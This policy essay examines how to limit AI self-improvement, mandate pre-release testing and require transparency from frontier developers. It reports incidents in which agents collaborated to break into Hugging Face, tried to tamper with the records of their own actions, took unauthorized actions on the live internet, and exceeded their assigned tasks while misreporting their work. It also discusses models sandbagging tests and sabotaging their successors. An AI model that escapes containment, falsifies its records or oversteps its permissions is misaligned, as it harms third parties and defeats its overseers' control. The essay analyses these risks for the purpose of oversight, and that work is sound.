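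Safety research and capability research often overlap. A model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and a better research assistant. A tool that lets researchers see why a model makes mistakes helps them correct dangerous behaviour and improve the model's mathematics scores. If a company could use a new model for any project with a safety purpose, it might soon justify most of its projects on safety grounds.

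Congress could instead exempt a short list of activities, such as testing the new model, repairing security faults and studying how to monitor AI systems. The company could do this work on separate computers, with a cap on the number of AI agents involved. Some useful safety research wouldn't be on the list, and the agency would need a quick way to add it. The exemption would also allow some capability gains, because people can't forget what they learn from a safety experiment. A narrow exemption would still be much harder to abuse than one that depended on the company's stated purpose.

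### How much a wait would slow research

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a new model arrives every 180 days. The old model makes research 1.5 times as fast as unaided work, and the new one makes it 2 times as fast. During the wait, the company keeps using the old model. With a 90-day wait, the average speed over the cycle is:

(90 × 1.5 + 90 × 2) ÷ 180 = 1.75

Without a wait, the company would do 360 days' worth of unaided work in 180 days. The table shows how much later it would finish the same work if it had to wait before using the new model:

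| Wait | Average speed over the cycle | Delay in finishing the same work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | None |
| 14 days | 1.96 | 3.5 days |
| 60 days | 1.83 | 15 days |
| 90 days | 1.75 | 22.5 days |
| 180 days | 1.50 | 45 days |

The delay is only a quarter of the wait because the old model is three-quarters as fast as the new one. Anthropic's 14-day wait would therefore delay it by about half a week. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, calls Amodei's proposed waiting periods "too fast" and says nothing Amodei proposes would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

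The example mostly supports Yoon on the waiting periods. Suppose the model after next again speeds up research by a third, to 2.67 times the unaided speed. With a 90-day wait each time, the average speed would rise from 1.75 in one cycle to 2.33 in the next. That is an increase of a third, the same as without a wait. The wait makes research slower at every point, but it doesn't stop the acceleration. Even a 180-day wait only puts the company one model behind. With a fixed cut-off date, however, the company would have to keep using the old model, and research would stay at about 1.5 times the unaided speed.

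However, a wait matters more when a new model is a big improvement. If the new model made research 5 times as fast instead of twice as fast, a 90-day wait would reduce the average speed from 5 to 3.25 and delay the same work by 63 days. Sudden jumps like this are what people fear most from recursive self-improvement, so the wait would at least slow research most when that was most useful.

The assumed 180 days between models may also be too long. The Indian Express reports that METR found Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October. If a new model arrived every 60 days and the wait lasted 90, the company would always have at least one newer model that it couldn't yet use for capability research. Each model would probably be a smaller advance on the last, though, and some might not be different enough to trigger a wait. The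 example also assumes that slower research wouldn't delay the next model. If it did, the wait would have a larger effect.

Yoon's broader claim goes too far, because the capability thresholds Amodei also proposes could stop the acceleration if they were strict. The waiting period is meant instead to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. Fourteen days is very short for that. Ninety days might be enough to find some serious faults, but nobody has shown that it is enough to find the most important ones.

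### What would settle whether such a rule is enforceable

Developers run their newest models on computers they control, so they can record which employee used which model, for how long and on what project. They can also block everyone except the safety team from using a new model. Thousands of AI agents doing forbidden research would be difficult to hide, because they would use a lot of computing power and leave a lot of records. A self-improvement limit could therefore be enforceable against large-scale automation even if it failed to prevent every small violation. For example, a researcher might ask a new model for an idea and repeat the answer to a colleague, which would be much easier to hide. Such violations matter more if progress comes mainly from a few good ideas than if it comes from huge numbers of experiments.

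Anthropic's 14-day wait is a good opportunity to test enforcement. Outside evaluators could check whether capability teams stopped using the new model, and whether work described as safety research increased suspiciously during those two weeks. They could also compare the speed of research before and after the wait ended. If the speed didn't change, either the new model wasn't much more useful than the old one or people were already using it during the wait.

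A second test could measure how well inspectors separate permitted work from forbidden work. Two teams could independently label the same 1,000 tasks from a company's records as safety research, capability research or something else. If they agreed on 950, a court could probably rely on their judgement in most cases. If they agreed on only 600, Congress would do better to restrict all internal use of new models, with a short list of exemptions.

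The most convincing test would be to have some of the company's engineers try to break the rule without getting caught. They might run capability experiments under a safety label, or use an unfinished version of a model, while inspectors who hadn't been told what to look for examined the records. The inspectors' success rate would be more informative than a company's assurance that it had complied. According to Scientific American, Anthropic has said that a slowdown would need a credible way to show that the leading laboratories had slowed. The test would have to take place at several companies, because inspectors who could follow Anthropic's records might not be able to follow those of a developer that organized its research differently or didn't want to cooperate.

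## Whether limiting self-improvement would prevent superintelligence

Even if inspectors could enforce a self-improvement limit perfectly, so that no AI system did any research on its successors, people could still do that research, as they did until recently. The limit would prevent superintelligence only if people could never build it without AI's help. Otherwise it would delay superintelligence, and how long would depend on how much AI would have sped up the research.

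### A simple model of the feedback loop

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of innovation that researchers have since applied to AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) builds on it, as do Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Its central equation, written as a proportional growth rate, is:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ × A^(−β)

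- A is the level of the software. When A doubles, a developer needs half as much computing power to train an equally good model.
- E is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- k is a constant that sets the overall speed.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.7, they make progress only about 1.6 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
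- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the growth rate falls by 29% each time A doubles, unless the company adds researchers.

With a fixed number of human researchers and β at 0.5, each doubling of A would take 41% longer than the one before, so progress would slow but never stop.

Now suppose AI does the research. A company that doubles the efficiency of its software can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E doubles whenever A does. The extra researchers speed up growth by a factor of 2^λ, while the harder problems slow it by a factor of 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(0.7 − 0.5), or about 1.15. Each doubling therefore takes 1 ÷ 1.15, or about 87%, as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 12 months, the second would take about ten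 and a half months and the sixth would take six.

Infinitely many of these doublings would take only 93 months, so the model predicts infinitely good software in just under eight years. Nobody expects that to happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the model leaves out the time each round of improvement takes. A developer has to train a new AI model before it can do any research, and growth can become infinite in a finite time only if this delay shrinks towards zero. A 90-day waiting period would prevent that and so rule out this kind of growth, but each round could still bring a larger improvement than the last.

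The model also describes only efficiency. Doubling A gives a company twice as many copies of an AI researcher but does not make each copy more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore treats the model as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### How large λ and β are

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, use the history of AI software to argue that the self-improvement loop could overcome diminishing returns even if developers got no more chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, argue that the size of the explosion would also depend on how much automation speeds up research at the start and how close the software is to its fundamental limits at that point.

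It is possible to estimate the ratio of λ to β by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each triples every year. The ratio is then exactly 1, on the border between acceleration and slowdown. But they also list other estimates of software progress, and the answer changes with the choice of estimate. The table keeps their assumption about research effort:

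| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | λ ÷ β | Growth if AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models) | 0.4 | Slows down |
| 2.5 times (frontier models) | 0.8 | Slows down |
| 3 times | 1.0 | Stays constant |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | Speeds up |
| 10 times | 2.1 | Speeds up |

The lowest three estimates cover only the initial training of a model, while the highest two cover every stage. Even so, a range from 0.4 to 2.1 means nobody can say with confidence which side of the border AI research is on.

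Limits on computing power make acceleration less likely. AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think, and in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power went to work other than final training runs. Suppose that research effort depends equally on the number of AI researchers and on the computing power available for experiments, and that this computing power stays fixed. When A doubles, effort rises by only 41%. With λ still at 0.7 and β at 0.5, each doubling would take 11% longer than the one before, instead of 13% less time.

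Researchers have tried to measure how well extra labour can replace experiments, but the results were inconclusive. There is also evidence that many software improvements help mainly at large scale. If so, a company might discover better methods but have to wait for the chips to use them. Eth and Davidson accept that experiments are expensive and training a model from scratch takes months, but they think developers could find ways around both obstacles.

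### Whether the loop is already running

AI still does only part of the research, so the loop is weaker today than in the model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its strength with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to an AI model's score. When λ equals β, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, which requires each point to increase that effort by about 15%.

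Anthropic's engineers reported in April 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. Over roughly the previous year, Claude's score had risen by 16 points from a level at which AI gave engineers little measurable help. That works out to a 9% productivity gain per point, so doubling the software would raise research effort by a little less than half. Better AI does speed up AI research, but on this estimate the effect is too weak for self-improvement to sustain itself.

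The 9% is probably too high as an average, because it rests on engineers' estimates of their own productivity. But it may be too low for the newest models, because AI became much more useful towards the end of the period. The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. If software efficiency were improving tenfold a year, the threshold would be about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. Two of the paper's authors write in a note for METR (2026) that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

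The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham's figures imply only 1.7 times. His later post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in messy real work. He cites internal data from OpenAI, where the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than prominent forecasts implied. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has not published comparable figures.

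The evidence of acceleration is strongest at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, the company estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more about six weeks before METR's report, and its later estimate was still below a doubling. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It also saw no shortage of chips, data or ideas that would stop further progress within 12 months, though it changed its mind about this several times during the investigation.

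This is good evidence that AI is speeding up research, but not that the speed-up will lead to further speed-ups. If better coding tools doubled the pace of research once, progress would then continue at the new pace without accelerating further. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the two cases using a number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. When the number is above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, they shrink. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, goes too far in saying that a doubled pace would mean Anthropic had largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement, because that definition requires more than a faster pace.

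AI agents may also be making only the easier discoveries. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares them to a robot that helps pick apples but takes only the low-hanging ones. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and each further 1% took about 16 hours of work. The models started near the end of that process with budgets of up to $10,000, and AI agents have made only small contributions so far, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. The contest is a hard test because people had already found most of the easy improvements, but the same may be true of frontier research.

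### What a limit would leave open

METR's estimates of Anthropic's pace with and without AI's extra help allow a rough calculation of what a perfect limit would achieve. Suppose that superintelligence was ten years away at the old rate, from before October 2025:

| Pace of progress | Time until superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times the old rate, under a perfect limit | 8.3 years |
| 1.9 times the old rate, with no further acceleration | 5.3 years |
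| 1.9 times the old rate, with the pace doubling every year | 2.2 years |

The limit would delay superintelligence by three years if the pace of progress otherwise stayed constant, and by six if it doubled every year. It would therefore help most if progress accelerated, which is the scenario people fear most. A real limit would probably cause a shorter delay, since most proposed designs let companies keep using older models. The starting figure of ten years is arbitrary, but superintelligence would still arrive in every row of the table with any other starting figure.

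Human researchers would continue to improve the software. They made most of the earlier progress, though frontier developers kept up the pace partly by hiring. Their staff numbers grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. This growth can't last, because a company with 5,000 employees that tripled its staff every year would have more than a million within five years. Human-led progress would probably slow, as the model predicts, but it would still add to earlier discoveries.

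Developers could also train larger models. The computing power used to train notable models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. By Cunningham's figures, that would add about 9 or 10 points a year to the capabilities index even if nobody improved the software. At that rate, developers would repeat Claude's 16-point gain in less than two years. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022.

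Growth in computing power could also slow. Chips need electricity and money, and local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If computing power stopped growing and ideas became much harder to find, a self-improvement limit might prevent superintelligence for decades, but the limit would do nothing to bring about either condition.

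Finally, companies could get more from the models they already have by running more copies or giving each one more time to think. Cunningham and colleagues cite research from 2023 which implies that running ten times as many copies of a model increases research output as much as switching to a model that scores 8 to 15 points higher. A self-improvement limit would stop a company from using those copies to build a better model, but not from using them to design weapons or break into computers. If millions of human-level copies could work together well enough, the group might amount to a superintelligence even though no single copy was one.

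The economist Noah Smith thinks the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" whether or not there is an intelligence explosion. That is a guess, but someone who shares it can't rely on a self-improvement limit to prevent superintelligence. Limiting how capable AI becomes would require a rule about the models themselves, such as the draft treaty's cap on training computation or a strict version of Amodei's capability thresholds.

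### Whether AI systems would want to improve themselves

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that part of the danger may be smaller than people assume. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, applies the usual argument about human beings and AI to an AI and its successor:

- A more capable AI with different goals could threaten whoever created it, including another AI.
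- An AI would find it about as hard as people do to make sure that a more capable system shared its goals.
- Understanding this danger is easier than improving AI, and improving AI is easier than aligning it.
- Therefore the first AI able to improve itself would probably see the danger, and would wait until it had solved alignment.

For example, an AI trained to make paper clips might come to value bending metal, because bending metal earned it rewards. If it trained a successor with the same rewards, the successor might discover that casting paper clips is faster and come to value casting instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but the first AI would consider the result a disaster. Salib predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if AI systems get their way.

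Salib's argument has little bearing on research that companies direct. At Anthropic or OpenAI, people decide whether to train the next model, and an AI that fixes a bug in the training code doesn't have to want a successor or even know that it is helping to build one. In a footnote, Salib excludes such tool-like systems from his argument and calls them a serious danger. He also accepts that people might create a dangerous superintelligence with no help from AI. His argument requires an AI that cares whether its goals survive, and a model trained to finish one task after another may not care.

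Salib suggests that more capable systems might try to stop people from building better ones by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing false results. This would slow progress toward superintelligence, but only because people had already lost control of their own research, so a government could hardly rely on it instead of a law. If he is right, there would be good reason to check research done by AI for sabotage.

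### What would settle the dispute

The most informative experiment would randomly assign each of a company's research teams either its newest model or the previous one, with the same computing power for every team. If a model that scored one point higher raised productivity by much more than 15%, we would probably be past Cunningham's threshold already. If the increase was 2% or 3%, Naam would look right. Companies may refuse to run the experiment because it would slow down half their teams. An easier alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

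Companies could also publish more of what they already know. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on the growth of software efficiency, spending on staff, experiments and running AI systems, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models in initial training improved over time and asked other companies to do the same, Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. Those figures would show whether the loop sustains itself only if the companies also disclosed how much computing power they used. If each doubling of software efficiency took less time than the last over several generations, after allowing for extra chips and staff, that would be strong evidence that the loop sustains itself.

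A company could test how much a limit would slow research by restricting a few teams to pre-2026 models for six months. METR's estimates suggest that these teams would work about two-thirds as fast as the others. If they worked only a tenth as fast, a limit would be almost as strong as a pause on research. But even that result wouldn't show that a limit would cap AI capabilities, because the restricted teams would still be making progress.

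## What mandatory testing before deployment can and cannot establish

A limit on self-improvement would still let people build stronger models, so a government relying on limited rules would also need a way to stop a model that had become too dangerous. Mandatory testing is supposed to provide one. The two companies that a testing law would affect most say they want one. Testing is one of Amodei's five principles, and Lehane (2026) says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wants to work with Congress on mandatory national requirements based on what models can do.

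### From a test to a decision

Suppose a regulator worries that a new model could help criminals shut down a hospital's computers. Getting from that worry to a decision takes five steps:

1. Evaluators describe how the harm would happen: who would use the model, what they could already do without it, and where they would need its help. This description is called a threat model.
2. They design a test of the difficult parts, such as breaking into a simulated office network.
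3. Someone sets a threshold, for example succeeding more than once in ten attempts.
4. The evaluators run the test and reach a verdict.
5. Someone with the power to block the model decides what to do about the verdict.

A mistake early in an evaluation can make the later steps useless. If the evaluators' threat model is one criminal using one copy of the AI model, they won't find out what hundreds of copies could do together.

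The test in this example measures capability. A low score is reassuring if the evaluators gave the model a fair chance to succeed. A model with a high score may still be safe to release, because it might refuse to help criminals or the company's filters might stop them. A safety case is meant to establish whether the model is safe to release for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries were the first to use safety cases. An AI developer could argue that its model isn't capable of the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model wouldn't attempt it. As models become more capable, developers can no longer make the first argument, which is the easiest to test.

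A good safety case for a chatbot with filters doesn't cover the same model used without filters inside the company that developed it. Even tests before internal deployment can come too late, because an agent can cause harm while it is still in training. Before training there is no model to test, so evaluators have to extrapolate from earlier or smaller models.

Companies' own policies typically call for evaluations during training and before and after deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The legal requirements are narrower. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, covers models that OpenAI has released, but covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight.

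### Who tests models now

In the United States, the main government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have all submitted models to it, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, says CAISI focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, so a company can decline.

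President Trump's June executive order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), adds a second voluntary process. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section on this process authorizes a mandatory licence or approval before release.

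Developers can't easily train a model to pass classified tests, but outsiders can't check whether the threshold is sensible. The order's threshold also doesn't cover biology or loss of control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers refuse to take part, if the definition is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that collecting sensitive details about models in government systems would make those systems a target for hackers.

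The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science and technology department, publishes more of its results than CAISI does, but it also depends on developers' cooperation and can't block a model. So in both countries the developer normally makes the final decision. The developer also writes its own thresholds and can change them. OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

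### What tests have found

AISI tests hacking skills with 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the average pass rates on the expert-level tasks in spring 2026:

| Model | Expert-level tasks passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

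GPT-5.5 took about ten minutes to finish one task that AISI thought might take a human expert 12 hours, according to Digital Today. AISI also simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to break into. GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in two of its ten attempts, and only one earlier model had done so.

These results distinguish between models of about the same age, and defenders learned from them about skills that other developers' models would probably soon have. But ten attempts are very few for a legal threshold. Two successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so a regulator using the one-in-ten threshold above couldn't tell whether GPT-5.5 had crossed it. A model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail all ten attempts about 5% of the time. Evaluators could fix this by running more attempts, which would take more computing power.

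Another AISI test measures what a model does when nobody has asked it to attack. The institute reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations, tampering with software that other people would later use. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) puts the rate at 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. AISI had switched off OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse, so customers might see much less of this. AISI tested a pre-release version but published the result 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. A regulator could use such a result to block a release only if the evaluators delivered it sooner.

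The best example of a test stopping a release is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes went beyond the task it had permission to do, and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was less "lazy" when tasks became hard, and that OpenAI had to trade off this persistence against the risk of unauthorized behaviour.

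This shows that a company will sometimes give up a planned product because of a test. It is weaker evidence about what a company would do if the dangerous model were the one customers most wanted. An assistant that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a safety risk, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. OpenAI could still use the model internally after shelving the release.

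### The evaluation that became an attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began as a test of hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company was running ExploitGym, an evaluation with 898 tasks. In each task, an AI agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full capabilities, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than it uses for customers. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated virtual computer without internet access.

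The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible. The agents rarely gave up, and on 8 July those that were stuck began leaving messages for one another in an internal system that supplied them with software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones.

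Many of the agents already had their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked, because they believed it would also check whether they had found them in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check that, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. In late May, during training, an internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know how serious this was. They rebuilt the system and restarted the evaluations. Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and OpenAI's security alerts didn't lead the company to the agents until 19 July. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may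 be optimistic, because OpenAI made it in hindsight, knowing what to look for.

The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a law requiring tests only before public release would not have applied to it. The evaluation, ExploitGym, scored how many hacking tasks a model solved. The danger came from agents working together and ignoring the limits of their task, which ExploitGym didn't score.

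Better security would help, but evaluators learn less about what a model can do if they leave its safeguards on, and they may be running a dangerous system if they switch them off. OpenAI found that the ordinary ChatGPT setup could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise its surroundings during ExploitGym, but someone who stole the model wouldn't use that setup.

Government testers also struggle to contain the agents they test. The UK AI Security Institute disclosed that in ten of 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and later described a more secure environment for its tests. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*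 (2026) reports that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents escaped, faked results or acted against their users' intentions.

After July, OpenAI told staff to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a very severe alert was false. On 20 September, another agent got around its restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. The alert may not have been severe enough for the 30-minute rule to apply, but the delay is still a useful measure of how long it takes to stop a model, even when the test works and the company has strong reasons to act quickly.

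### Where the measurements run out

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, this was about 12 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that it was at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Once a model solves nearly every task in the set, evaluators can't tell whether it is slightly or vastly better than the tasks require.

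Evaluators could write longer tasks. Suppose they wrote 50 tasks that each took a person 160 hours, or about a month of work, and timed three people on each. That would take 24,000 hours, or about 12 years of one person's working time. A government could easily afford this, but it would have to start early, because Anthropic estimates in *When AI builds itself* that the length of task AI can handle doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a model would go from 16 hours to 160 in about 13 months. Evaluators could not time people on tasks that no person can do. They could still check whether a model had broken into a simulated network, but grading a plan that was better than any expert's would be much harder.

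A model might also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. During the Hugging Face attack, agents reasoned at length about how the scoring program would judge them. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records contained minor falsifications. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to deceive the scoring program, not people. The agents didn't seem interested in disguising their written reasoning, so investigators could still learn a lot by reading it.

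Those agents were trying to get higher scores, but a model that was trying to get released would have reason to do worse on a test of dangerous skills and better on a test of good behaviour. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model would do something dangerous when nobody was watching, that such a model would recognize the tests and pass them half the time, and that a safe model would always pass. A pass then lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 11%. To lower it to 1%, the tests would have to catch 96% of dangerous models. Nobody knows how close today's tests come to that, because there is no large collection of models known to be deceptive to try them on.

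### The objection to relying on safety cases

Under what the AI Futures Project calls safety-case-based pacing, a company has to convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape control before deploying it. If it can't, it has to halt development until it has dealt with their concerns. Westover argues that this would be the wrong way to slow AI down even if the auditors were never wrong. He imagines a magic box that shows whether deploying a model in a certain way would directly cause harm. A company that followed the box's results could still develop AI as fast as it liked until it built the first dangerous model.

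Mandatory testing might not stop AI development in time. Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may be worse than the driver thinks. OpenAI's two and a half hours in September give some support to this worry. Testing also wouldn't prevent theft, since a harmless model would pass even if spies were copying the methods behind it. Westover also thinks the rule would give companies a reason to avoid releasing models or testing them on tasks where they might misbehave, which would leave everyone else less aware of what AI can do.

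Real auditors would be much worse than the magic box. Westover says that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on their own judgement of long, confusing arguments while companies pressed them for approval. They might also favour one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety. He thinks companies would probably carry on as before, but with official approval.

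The usual reply is that imperfect tests backed by a power to block are better than none. Mowshowitz doubts that testing and auditing requirements would have any "teeth", but adds that "we do have to try". Amodei's version avoids some of Westover's objections because, as Hot Air notes, it isn't limited to release and its security tests would cover a company's secret methods as well as its weights. A company with poor security could therefore fail even if its model was harmless.

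Whether a bad test is better than none depends on how people would behave without it. Suppose companies have ten dangerous models ready for release and, without a test, would hold back five out of caution. If everyone relies on a test instead, one that catches six models lets four be released, but one that catches four lets six be released, which is worse for the public than having no test. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that some caution of this kind exists and that a weak official test could replace it. A rule would reduce this risk if the test could only add a reason to block a model and passing it gave the company no legal protection.

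The burden of proof matters even more. If Westover is right that nobody can make a compelling safety case for a dangerously capable model, a regulator who insisted on one would have to refuse every such model. The rule would then work much like a prohibition that ended when the science improved. A regulator who accepted a merely plausible case would approve most of them. Supporters of safety cases rarely say which standard they have in mind. Westover predicts that political pressure would push regulators towards the lenient one. That seems likely under a president who opposes binding rules, though less certain after a serious accident.

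### Whether tests could give enough warning

Tests can show that models are becoming more dangerous, as the British hacking results already do. But tests can't yet show how close a model is to superintelligence, because nobody knows what score would correspond to it. A regulator would have to set the threshold well below any level that might be dangerous and guess how large to make the margin, as the treaty drafters did with their ceiling on training.

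The margin also depends on how quickly the government can act. Suppose it takes six months to confirm a worrying result, hear the company's objections and halt the work. If the length of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, that length will grow 2.8-fold before the work stops. If self-improvement shortened the doubling time to two months, it would grow eightfold. Testing only finished models adds to the delay, because a large jump in capability might happen within a single training run. Evaluators could reduce the delay by testing unfinished versions during training, with the power to halt the run immediately and hear objections afterwards.

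On present evidence, tests done only before release probably wouldn't detect the approach of superintelligence early enough if the regulator had to prove danger. Tests throughout training might, if the threshold were low and an unclear result counted as a failure. AI companies would fight such a demanding rule almost as hard as a ban.

An experiment could show whether regulators can reliably stop training runs before the models become dangerous. Before each large run, evaluators could predict the new model's scores on dangerous tasks that the developer had never seen, and publish the predictions afterwards. If the predictions were consistently close over several generations, including at least one sudden improvement, regulators could have some confidence in stopping a run in time. If models kept scoring higher than predicted, no threshold for stopping a run would leave a reliable margin.

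The other experiment would test the evaluators. Developers could train some models to hide a dangerous skill or to misbehave only when unobserved, mix them with ordinary ones, and ask evaluators to find them. The sample would have to be large. Evaluators who caught all 20 planted models could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%, and they would need to catch about 300 in a row to show that it was below 1%. Even then, a superintelligence might hide things better than any model trained to do so. But if evaluators missed several of the first 20, a passed test should not count as a reason to let development continue.

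## What transparency duties and embedded evaluators reveal

Evaluators can test only the models that a developer hands over. A regulator has to rely on the developer's disclosures, or on someone inside the company, to learn which other models exist, how the company uses them internally and whether any have caused trouble. California and the European Union already require some disclosure from frontier developers, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI have also let in outside evaluators, though no law required it.

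### What the four laws require

California's SB 53 was the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It passed a year after the governor vetoed a stricter bill. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 borrow much from SB 53. The EU's AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and its strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk".

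| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same, for models developed or operating in New York | Developers of the most advanced models; audits and risk summaries only for large ones | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; strictest duties usually start at 10^25 operations |
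| What the public sees | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same | Much the same, plus audit results | A summary of the training data |
| What officials see | Incidents and internal risk summaries, sent to the Office of Emergency Services | Incidents, sent to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Incidents and audit reports, sent to the emergency agency and the attorney general; the agency also gets internal risk summaries | Serious incidents, and technical documents on request, sent to the EU's AI Office |
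| Internal deployment | Yes, in confidential summaries | Yes; incident reports must mention internal use | Yes, in regular summaries | Partly; the duties attach to models placed on the EU market |
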